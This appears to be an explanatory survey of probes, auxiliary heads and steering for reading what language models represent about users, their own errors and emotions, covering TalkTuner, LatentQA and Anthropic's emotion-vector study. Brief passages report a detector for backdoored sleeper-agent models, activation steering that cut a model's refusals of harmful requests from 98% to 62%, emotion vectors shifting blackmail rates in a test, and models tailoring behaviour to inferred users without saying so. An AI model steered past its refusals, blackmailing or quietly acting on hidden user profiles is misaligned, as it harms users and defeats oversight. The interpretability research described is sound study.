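# Probes and auxiliary heads for reading what a language model represents about its user and itself

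## What a probe is and what its score means

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. A probe is a small classifier that uses those internal numbers to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or the likely age of the person typing. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model's own weights fixed. An auxiliary head serves a similar purpose but is part of the model. It is an extra output alongside the one that predicts the next piece of text, and developers train it to indicate something else, such as whether the answer in progress is likely to be wrong.

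Probes began as a tool for studying grammar in neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, places the peak of that work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a network's layers. Researchers now use probes to read a chatbot's user model, which is what its internal activations represent about the user's traits, emotions and intentions, and to predict the chatbot's own errors and behaviour. Whether a user, developer or regulator can treat a probe's score as a measurement depends on details of how probes work.

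### From text to activations

A language model's software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which revise these lists through a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, each activation has 896 numbers.

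Each layer makes two additions to the list. An attention module gathers information from other positions in the text: for each token it takes a weighted average of material from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well they match. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, then transforms each token's list separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer l as

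```
a[l] = h[l−1] + Attention(h[l−1])
h[l] = a[l] + MLP(a[l])
```

where h[0] is the starting list. Since every module adds to what is already there, h[l] equals the starting list plus everything that earlier modules wrote. This running sum is the residual stream, and most probes read it. After the last layer the model converts the activation of the final token into probabilities for the next one.

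Attention moves information along the text, so an activation may hold a lot of information unrelated to its own token. The activation for a full stop, for example, can carry information about the whole sentence before it. A researcher therefore has to choose both the token position and the layer to probe. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, index each activation by these two values.

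Researchers often apply a probe at the last token of a message, because in a chatbot that is the first position that can reflect the whole message. The other common choice is to average over tokens. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a text except padding and special markers. Averaging means researchers don't have to guess where the information is, but it shrinks a signal present in only one token out of a thousand to a thousandth of its size. To choose a layer, researchers usually train a probe at each one and keep the probe that does best on a validation set. Its score on that set is slightly inflated because the set was used to select it, so a fair score requires further examples that played no part in the choice.

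### Two linear probes, with numbers

A linear probe scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its numbers, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, which amounts to measuring h along one direction. The standard version is logistic regression:

```
p = sigmoid(w·h + b),   where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p comes out near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. The other usual version needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

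```
d = mean(h over positives) − mean(h over negatives),   score = d·h
```

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and the label was "this user is new to programming". Four training conversations give these values:

| User | Activation h | Score d·h | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Novice | (4, 1) | 6 | 0.998 |
| Expert | (0, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Expert | (2, 4) | −4 | 0.02 |

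The novices average (3, 1) and the experts (1, 3), so d = (2, −2), and the score is twice the first number minus twice the second. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 2), scores 0, which makes 0 a natural threshold. The last column shows what a logistic probe with w = (2, −2) and b = 0 would output. In practice, the weights found by logistic regression often differ from d, because the fit depends on how the numbers vary together as well as on the averages.

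The probe can be tested on four new conversations. Two are with novices, at (4, 2) and (2, 1.5), which score 4 and 1, and two are with experts, at (3, 2) and (1, 3), which score 2 and −4. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here the novices are the positive examples, and the novice scores higher in three of the four novice-expert pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative cases (in safety work, harmless cases) that the detector flags, does. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags one of the two experts, a rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the rate to zero, but the probe then misses one of the novices. Anyone deploying a detector needs both figures, because even a 1% false-positive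 rate means ten thousand wrongly flagged conversations in every million harmless ones.

### Nonlinear probes

Some patterns defeat any single direction. Let the positive examples sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the negative ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between the means is zero, and no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can. The usual kind is itself a small MLP, with a hidden layer between the activation and the answer:

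```
output = softmax(W₂ · g(W₁ · h))
```

Here g sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Other designs add attention over the tokens of a text.

MLP probes, which have hidden layers, are more accurate than simpler probes on some tasks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to find which word in a sentence each other word depends on grammatically. A probe without a hidden layer got 89.0% right, and MLP probes got 92.3% and 93.9%. But as Barez and colleagues point out, high accuracy from a complex probe may mean that the model encodes the property in a complicated form, or only that a powerful enough classifier can compute the property from the activations. They recommend using the simplest probe that works and being cautious when an MLP succeeds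 and a linear probe fails.

### Auxiliary heads

An auxiliary head can have exactly the same formula as a probe. The difference lies in which weights the training changes. To train a probe, researchers minimise its prediction error by adjusting the probe alone. To train a head jointly with the model, they minimise

```
loss = language loss + λ × head loss
```

and adjust the head and the model together, where λ sets how much the head's task counts. The head's errors then also push on the layers below, and the model may come to encode the property more clearly because the head needs it. Developers may want that; a model that carries a clean signal of its own coming errors is easier to supervise. But the reading then describes the model after this training, and it is no evidence that the same information was there before. If developers freeze the model while they train the head, nothing below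 it changes, and the head is a probe under another name.

### What a high score leaves open

A probe can score well by memorising. To measure how much a probe does this, Hewitt and Liang compared two tasks. The real task was to label each English word in context with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word was given a random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could only learn the labels word by word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while an MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP's extra capacity added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss on the real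 task, so a nonlinear probe isn't necessarily a bad choice, though finding good settings took a search.

Selectivity also changes how layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that the control score measures only the probe's own abilities, since the activations may also help with the random task. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on random labels, which would have ranked it as the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A low control score therefore counts in a probe's favor, but a high one may come from the probe, the activations, or both.

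Random labels can reveal that a probe is memorising, but not that it relies on a shortcut, which is some other property that happens to go along with the label. Suppose the novices in the example above all came from a homework site and the experts from a forum for engineers. A probe that had learned to tell the two sites apart would score perfectly, and it would be reading something the activations do contain. Detecting this requires a control built around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position, which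 keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other link between the activations and the label. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in the other.

A probe can also detect information that a model represents but does not use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in the networks' sentence representations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when that type of network had trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data. Guessing would have given 50%. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made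 word representations the networks started with. When the researchers used random ones instead, accuracy for that type of network fell to about 61%. These were small networks of an older design, but a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet has far more opportunity to represent facts that play no part in a given reply.

### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and ablation removes whatever the activation has along that direction:

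```
steering:   h′ = h + α·d
ablation:   h′ = h − (h·d / d·d) · d
```

In the two-number example, steering the expert at (0, 2) with α = 1 gives (2, 0). The score goes from −4 to 4, and a logistic probe would now be 98% sure of a novice. Ablation takes (4, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) and (0, 2) to (1, 1). Every point lands where the two numbers are equal, so the score is always 0 and the probe can no longer distinguish novices from experts. The arithmetic guarantees these results, so testing the model requires letting it continue from the altered activation. If its explanations become simpler after steering, and if ablation removes the difference between its replies to novices and to experts, that is some evidence that the direction matters.

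In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration that a probe can decode information a model doesn't use. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. For each of six grammatical properties, they trained a linear probe, removed the information it had found, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe for coarse part of speech was 92% accurate, and removing that information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy gave essentially no indication of how much removal would reduce word-prediction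 accuracy.

Damaging an activation in any direction may hurt a model's performance, though, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. For coarse part of speech, this lowered word-prediction accuracy only to 89.7%, so most of the loss can be attributed to the property itself. Experiments without this control are hard to interpret. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for a moral category most harms performance on text about that category, but notes that, without random directions for comparison, this could be a generic effect of intervening.

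Random directions are difficult to use as a control. They vary a lot, and *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that a single lucky draw can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. They can also affect behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model along a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points. The probe's direction had a much larger effect, exceeding the random shift by 24 points when added and 18 points when subtracted. Random removals can also change the activations less than deliberate ones. Khan and colleagues found that removing seven deliberately chosen dimensions in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 4.7% of the activations' energy (their squared length), while removing seven random ones changed 0.8%. They then matched the energy of the two removals and repeated the comparison with fifty random draws.

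The removal method can itself hide the effect of removing a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with gentler methods. In one test, with the word to be predicted hidden, BERT started at 57.0% accuracy. With the original procedure, accuracy fell to 17.0% when the property was removed and to 9.2% when random directions were removed as a control. With mean projection, which removes the difference between class means, accuracy was 44.6% after removing the property and 56.7% after the control, so an effect of the property was visible again.

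Even a well-controlled result supports only a limited conclusion. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If steering along a direction changes the model's behavior, the model may still not ordinarily rely on that direction. Steering can also fail because of the set-up. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that recovered perfectly whether an answer was true, and a direction that had no orderly effect on the model's truthfulness when added in small amounts. But the model was already giving no truthful answers in that setting, so the test could only have detected an increase.

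### Four separate claims

Someone who reports that a probe "detects that the user is a novice" is making four claims at once, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

1. The information is decodable. A classifier recovers the label from activations it has not seen, and does clearly better than controls with random or shuffled labels.
2. The label means what it says. The probe tracks inexperience, and not the website, the writing style or the method by which someone produced the training conversations.
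3. The model uses the information. Changing it changes the replies in the expected way, by more than comparable random changes do.
4. The reading holds on new data. The probe keeps working under distribution shift, that is, when the data it meets in use differ from the data it was trained on.

How many of these claims a person needs to establish depends on what the probe is for. If a user suspects that a chatbot talks down to her because of what it has inferred about her, she is claiming that the model uses the inference, and a probe's accuracy cannot show whether it does. A developer who only wants a warning doesn't need to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector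 for them from the difference between class means, using simple pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. None of the pairs contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the detector identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

It is striking that this probe worked so far from its training data, with no account of the mechanism. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to the training, which had left triggered and untriggered activations so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Differences between real users, which nobody planted, may be much smaller.

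## The TalkTuner dashboard, which shows users what a chatbot infers about them

In 2024, researchers at Harvard built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows what the chatbot appears to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status. Users can change an inference and ask again, either because they think it is wrong or to see what difference it makes. This was the first full test of showing probe readings to users, because the team trained the probes, designed the interface and then studied people using it. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023 that has long since been superseded. Other researchers have taken up parts of the work on more recent models, and their results are often more informative than the original ones about what such a dashboard measures.

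### Where the readings come from

Training the probes required conversations labelled with the user's traits. Real chat logs seldom have these labels, so the team generated synthetic conversations in which a language model played a user with an assigned trait, and used that trait as the label.

The researchers then appended an unfinished sentence to each conversation, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", filling in an attribute such as age or gender. They took the activation at the end of that sentence, where the model would have to state the attribute's value. They trained a separate linear probe for each category, such as low, middle or high socioeconomic status. The probes reached accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98 on synthetic conversations held back for validation.

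The appended sentence makes the model's inferences about the user easier to locate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an experiment in which users mentioned a fact about themselves and asked for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The researchers traced which internal units led the model to write a word such as "Male", and found that its inferences about the user had no fixed token position, which makes them hard to read. An unfinished sentence about the user's age gathers the information relevant to age at one known position.

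The prompt also effectively asks the model about the user, so the model may compute a guess about age that it would never have computed while answering a request for a recipe. A high score therefore shows that the model can infer the trait when prompted, but not whether the inference was already shaping its replies.

The sentence has become a fairly standard tool. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used it to track what a model inferred about a user during a conversation. They measured this when users introduced themselves and again after one, three and six more rounds. They left the sentence out of the dialogue history so that the measurements could not affect later replies.

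### Why a good reading probe can be a poor control

The dashboard's controls steer the model along a probe's direction. The team trained a second set of probes for this instead of using the reading probes. These control probes used the last token of the user's own message, with no sentence appended. They were slightly less accurate than the reading probes at telling users apart, but they steered better. In a test of only 30 questions per attribute, the control probes changed the replies as intended on 28 to 30 questions (93% to 100%), compared with 24 to 28 (80% to 93%) for the reading probes.

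The likely reason is that the two sets of probes come from different moments in the model's processing. At the end of "I think the age of this user is", the model is about to name an age, so the direction that best separates the categories there may have a lot to do with choosing that word. At the end of the user's message, the model is about to answer, so a direction found there is more likely to be one the answer depends on.

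In one of the team's examples, the chatbot suggested different flights to Hawaii in response to the same question, depending on how the researchers had set the user model. The reply doesn't show what the chatbot has inferred about the user, so someone who gets one list can't know that another person would have got a different one. This is the best argument for a dashboard with controls, since an ordinary user could find out only by changing the setting and asking again.

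Later studies found larger gaps between reading and steering. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a reading and a control together. They first gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as which income level was most likely. Then they put the same questions to a second copy that had not seen the conversation, and passed it a compressed version of the first copy's activation:

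```
read:    v = A·h                 (4,096 numbers reduced to 128)
write:   h′ = h_question + B·v
```

Here h is the activation at the end of the conversation and h_question is the second copy's activation while it processes the question. Training adjusts only A and B to make the second copy's answers match the first copy's as closely as possible. All the information the second copy receives about the user must pass through the 128 numbers in v, so the method selects information that the model can use as well as information that a classifier can find.

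Probes trained on v did nearly as well as probes trained on the full activation, scoring within four percentage points of them, but v worked better for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction computed from v changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the intended value, compared with 21% for a direction computed from full activations and 13% for random directions. The advantage of v was smaller in the other two models that Holmov and colleagues tested, at 13 and 23 points. In one of those, Qwen3-8B, random directions alone changed 27% of the answers.

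Steering with v changed the targeted attribute in 78% of cases, but it also changed answers about the twelve other attributes in 37%. If a dashboard's controls had the same side effect, a user who corrected the chatbot's inference about her gender might unintentionally change what it inferred about her income.

Letting users control these attributes also creates a security problem. One attribute was whether the user's intent seemed benign, and steering Llama-3.1-8B towards "benign" cut its refusals of a fixed set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. TalkTuner's four attributes didn't include intent. A company that let users control what a chatbot infers about them would have to exclude some inferences, such as this one.

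Successful steering doesn't prove that a model ordinarily relies on a direction, so the TalkTuner team looked for further evidence in a follow-up on several open models, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. They measured how much a change in the user's attributes changed the probe's reading, and then what effect the change in the model's internal representation had. Their poster reports that the user model played a causal role in every chatbot tested, but the abstract says only that the analysis "suggests" such a role. Chen and colleagues call the measurement delicate because the cues are subtle and other differences between users can confound it.

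### Nineteen people and their dashboards

The Harvard team then watched 19 people use TalkTuner. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right about the participants 78% of the time on average, well below the 94% to 98% on synthetic conversations. This gap is expected, because a language model playing a role tends to give many clues about its character, while a person asking for help with an itinerary may reveal very little.

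The readings were also less accurate for women. Across all turns, including early ones when the chatbot had little information about the user, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The chatbot could have tended to mistake women for men or misjudge other things about them, or the probes could have been trained on synthetic women who were less realistic than the synthetic men. Nineteen people are too few to determine the cause or to be confident about the size of the gap.

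Participants generally liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The readings also affected how much participants trusted the chatbot, made some of them uncomfortable and raised worries about privacy. A chatbot makes the same inferences about users who have no display, so the discomfort is not necessarily an argument against dashboards. But a dashboard turns what were only activations into a readable list of guesses about a user's class and education, which somebody could see over her shoulder or a company could store. Holmov and colleagues warn that their own readings could be used to profile users and say that nobody should use them to make decisions about individuals. Whether a company may lawfully infer such traits is a separate question.

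### Accurate about whom?

One man in the study got suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard showed him that the chatbot had inferred he was a woman. That reading would count as an error in the 78% figure because it was wrong about his gender. But the dashboard is meant to explain the chatbot's behaviour, and it worked as intended here by accurately showing the inference behind the advice.

Suppose instead that the dashboard had shown "male" while the chatbot went on suggesting dresses. The reading would have counted as correct, but it would have given the man a false explanation of the chatbot's suggestions. A reading can therefore be right about the user but wrong about the model, or the reverse, and TalkTuner's headline figures measure only whether it is right about the user. The distinction matters less for the synthetic conversations, because their clues are so plain that a competent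 model will usually infer the assigned role. It matters most for real users who don't fit the stereotype, who also have the most reason to look at the dashboard.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research organisation, tried to measure the second kind of accuracy directly. They defined a model's revealed belief about a user as the assumption that its replies imply, where "belief" means only a consistent pattern in behaviour. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, the reply implies that the user lives in Japan. The researchers added a question of this kind to the conversation, generated several replies, and used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge which attribute each reply implied. They averaged the judgements to get a probability for each value of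 the attribute.

To read these beliefs from activations, Choi and colleagues at Transluce used LatentQA, a method introduced by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024). It trains a second language model, the decoder, to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, instead of training a small classifier for each trait. The team trained decoders for two sizes of Llama 3.1 on synthetic prompts covering 74 kinds of user attribute, with about 79,000 prompts for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger. They kept only prompts where the model's replies fitted the attribute. They held out gender and five other attributes from training to test whether the decoder could answer questions about attributes it had not been trained on.

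The test on real people used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder identified the participant's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers simply asked the model to guess, so it is a poor way to find out about people. But it matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which was better than a linear probe trained on participants' actual gender. This is important for dashboards because a probe trained on the truth about users can pick up clues that the model itself doesn't use.

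A decoder that is itself a language model has the capacity to work out an answer on its own, which is a more serious form of the problem that Hewitt and Liang found with MLP probes. Choi and colleagues address this mainly by intervening on the model. They edited particular circuits to change its activations in ways the decoder had not seen in training, and the decoder's readings predicted the resulting changes in behaviour. They also found the same difference between reading and steering as the other teams. The decoder could often read an attribute from one middle layer, but it needed all the layers at once to steer reliably. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) instead limits what reaches the decoder by passing the activations through a bottleneck that lets only a few concepts through at a time, and then finetunes on the Transluce data. Its decoder outperformed both LatentQA and direct prompting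 on tasks that included surfacing user attributes.

Revealed beliefs are themselves hard to measure, because the question can influence the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the earlier conversation. For PRISM, they found only two requests that were not badly skewed, for a Wikipedia information box and for an obituary. Those worked only for gender and only in the smaller model.

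Holmov and colleagues' multiple-choice questions gave the opposite result. Averaged over tens of thousands of conversations, the "default user" of three models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, was male and European, though the probes read both traits with less confidence than benign intent. Choi and colleagues mention that the model assumes by default that users are American. The two teams used different conversations and questions, so neither result refutes the other. But if the inferred gender is female for a story request and male for a multiple-choice question, the model may have no single belief about gender for a dashboard to display. Choi and colleagues concede that a model's "true" representation of an attribute may not be well defined, and accept a reading that predicts behaviour. A dashboard built on that principle would do better to show the predicted behaviour, for instance that the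 model will assume the user is a woman when giving clothing advice, than to show "female: 80%".

### From role-play to ordinary conversation

Probe performance may drop more between synthetic and real conversations than TalkTuner's figures show. Holmov and colleagues built a training set of 15,000 prompts modeled on *Reading Between the Prompts*, each with an explicit cue about the user followed by an unrelated task. They scored probes by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false ones and weights rare and common categories equally. Probes trained on these prompts scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts. Another test set combined real chats and adversarial prompts, and probes had to predict the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. The same probes scored 0.39 to 0.43 on this set, while probes trained on conversations like those in it scored 0.70 to 0.72.

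This comparison changed both the conversations and the meaning of the label, which went from a trait that researchers had planted to one that the model had guessed. Some of the drop may come from the change in labels. The cues were also cruder than TalkTuner's, a single remark at the start of a message rather than a whole role-played conversation, so 0.4 should not be taken as an estimate of how TalkTuner's probes would do. Still, the result means that a validation score near 1 on synthetic users is very weak evidence of how well a dashboard will perform with real ones. Anyone building a dashboard now would want training conversations from actual use, with labels that come from the model's behaviour.

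Such a dashboard would also depend on the company that runs the chatbot. All the models in these studies have public weights, so researchers can read their activations. Users of a closed chatbot can't read its activations, and they have no other good way to learn what it infers about them. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 Transluce study by Zhong and others, which found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user to be and seldom mention it.

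### A display for people who design chatbots

TalkTuner shows users what a chatbot infers about them. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) instead showed people how their own instructions would affect a chatbot. Many companies now let customers create a companion by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation. A prompt that asks for a supportive chatbot can produce one that flatters, and the person who wrote it may not find out until later.

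The interface scores each prompt on eight scales, including empathy, formality, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). For each scale, the team computed a direction as the difference between class means. For empathy, they had one model write pairs of system prompts, one requiring compassion and the other detachment, along with 40 situations such as a friend losing a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered each situation under each prompt, which gave 400 responses. A third model checked that the responses showed the intended trait, and the team averaged the activations for the responses that passed. To score a new prompt, the software measures the activation of its last token along the direction. A circular chart shows the results as 16 traits, two for each scale, with "honest" and "sycophantic", for example, at opposite ends of one scale.

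The scores are better for some traits than others. The team tested them on prompts that a language model had written to express a trait at a level from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. The chart was therefore weakest on two of the three traits the team had included for safety reasons. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

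In an online study, 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, predicted its traits and then talked to it for ten minutes. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse (the sixteenth, toxicity, never appeared). People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious, formal and sycophantic. But for every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to have prompts that scored higher, so they weren't simply guessing.

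Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but they compared the predictions only with the scores, not with what the chatbots went on to say. A user who expected an honest chatbot may have been right even if its honesty score was middling. Some of the 11 errors may also be the same misjudgment counted twice, because participants answered only eight questions and one answer could count as expecting both too much honesty and too little sycophancy. Karny and colleagues note that converting the answers to the scale of the scores may have made them look more extreme than participants intended. The study does establish a mismatch between users' expectations and the activations, but for the weaker traits the fault could easily be in the scores.

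Half of the participants, roughly, saw the chart before chatting, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Those who saw it rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again. On almost everything else the two groups were alike:

| Outcome | With chart | Without chart |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Satisfaction with the character (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
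| Trust after chatting (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |

The difference in trust was the only statistically significant result among ten comparisons of the groups' questionnaire answers, and only barely (p = 0.042). If the chart had no effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The increase in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. The finished chatbots had similar traits in both groups, and people who had seen the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The study could not measure whether they had actually become better at it, because participants predicted the traits only once, before the chart appeared.

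Karny and colleagues plausibly suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that ten minutes was too short. The chart did work as the designers had hoped for one participant. It indicated that the chatbot was not prioritizing the honesty the participant had asked for, and the chatbot then gave false information. But of all the traits, the scores captured hallucination worst, so this may have been luck.

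If the increase in trust is real, it has both good and bad sides. Karny and colleagues see it as a response to openness, and point out that people did not become overconfident about predicting the chatbot. However, the chart raised trust whether or not a particular chatbot deserved it, and a chart with inaccurate scores might have done the same. TalkTuner's users know their own age and gender, so they can at least spot a wrong reading, but a chatbot's designer can check a sycophancy score only by talking to the chatbot for long enough.

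## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and whose emotion they read

The empathy scores that Karny's team showed to chatbot designers came from 400 responses that a language model had written on request. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used a similar method on a much larger scale to study emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the leading models. An emotion vector is a direction in activation space associated with text about a given emotion. Adding some of these vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour, including how often it used blackmail in a test.

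The researchers call this "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of a person under the influence of an emotion. They stress that the term does not imply that the model feels anything. It is unclear whose emotion a vector reads, because a conversation has at least two parties and often mentions others.

### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as "afraid" and "worthless". It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a traveller whose delayed flight makes them miss an important event, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought. Without this rule, the vector for desperation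 might have detected little more than the word "desperate".

The researchers then turned the stories into vectors in four steps.

1. They ran each story through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
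4. They removed components found in neutral text. To find these, they collected activations on dialogues without emotional content and identified the main directions along which those activations varied, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation.

In symbols, where U holds the neutral directions as columns of length 1, all at right angles to each other:

```
v  = mean(h over stories for the emotion) − mean(h over all emotions)
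v′ = v − U·Uᵀ·v
```

Step 3 compares each emotion with other emotions, not with neutral text, so the "desperate" vector captures how stories about desperate people differ from stories about emotional people in general.

Step 4 made little difference to the main findings in Sonnet 4.5, although it made the readings vary less from token to token. It can matter far more in other models. When Khan and colleagues applied a similar step to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average AUROC for telling emotions apart rose from 0.616 to 0.883. At the layer they used, a single direction accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text, so if an emotion vector overlaps even slightly with that direction, the reading will mostly measure something other than emotion.

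The labels in all this work describe text. In Anthropic's study, a label is the emotion that a language model was told to portray, and nobody measured what any person felt. Studies that use real messages also label the text without measuring the writer's feelings. For *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) had a language model label around 400,000 short texts, many of them Reddit comments. One of their printed examples, a gushing message that tells somebody "you're amazing!!", is labeled sadness. A high "sad" reading means that the activations resemble those for text labeled "sad". The person who typed the message may feel something else, or not feel much at all.

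### Readings that follow meaning

A vector could still be responding to emotional vocabulary. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sets of messages that differ only in one number, which changes how alarming the situation is. In one set, a user says he feels great, has just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and would like help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other.

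In the model's early layers, the "terrified" reading did not clearly differ between the two versions. In later layers it was higher for the larger dose, especially at the last token before the reply. The versions differ by only one digit, so the difference in the reading must come from what the number means when combined with the name of the drug.

The user is cheerful in both versions, but the "terrified" reading begins to rise during his own message, before the reply starts. It reflects the danger of the situation as the model represents it and doesn't measure whether he is afraid. A dashboard that displayed "user: terrified" would be wrong about him, even though the reading did detect the danger, which is the most important fact in the conversation.

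In other tests, later layers also took more of the context into account. When a user says she is *not* feeling some emotion, the early layers respond to the emotion word much as if she had said she was, but by the late layers the reading has dropped to nearly zero. In another test, users said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. The late layers still reflected that difference during the party description. A probe on an early layer would have missed both distinctions, so the choice of layer for a dashboard partly determines whether it measures the emotion associated with individual words or with the situation the user describes.

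### The user's message and the reply

The user's emotion and the tone of a suitable reply are similar in many conversations, which makes them hard to separate. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight user messages for which the two should differ. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. In another, the user complains that the last answer was a waste of time.

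Emotion-vector readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the last token before the reply, the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). The "loving" reading rose substantially from the first position to the second in all eight conversations, whatever the user had expressed.

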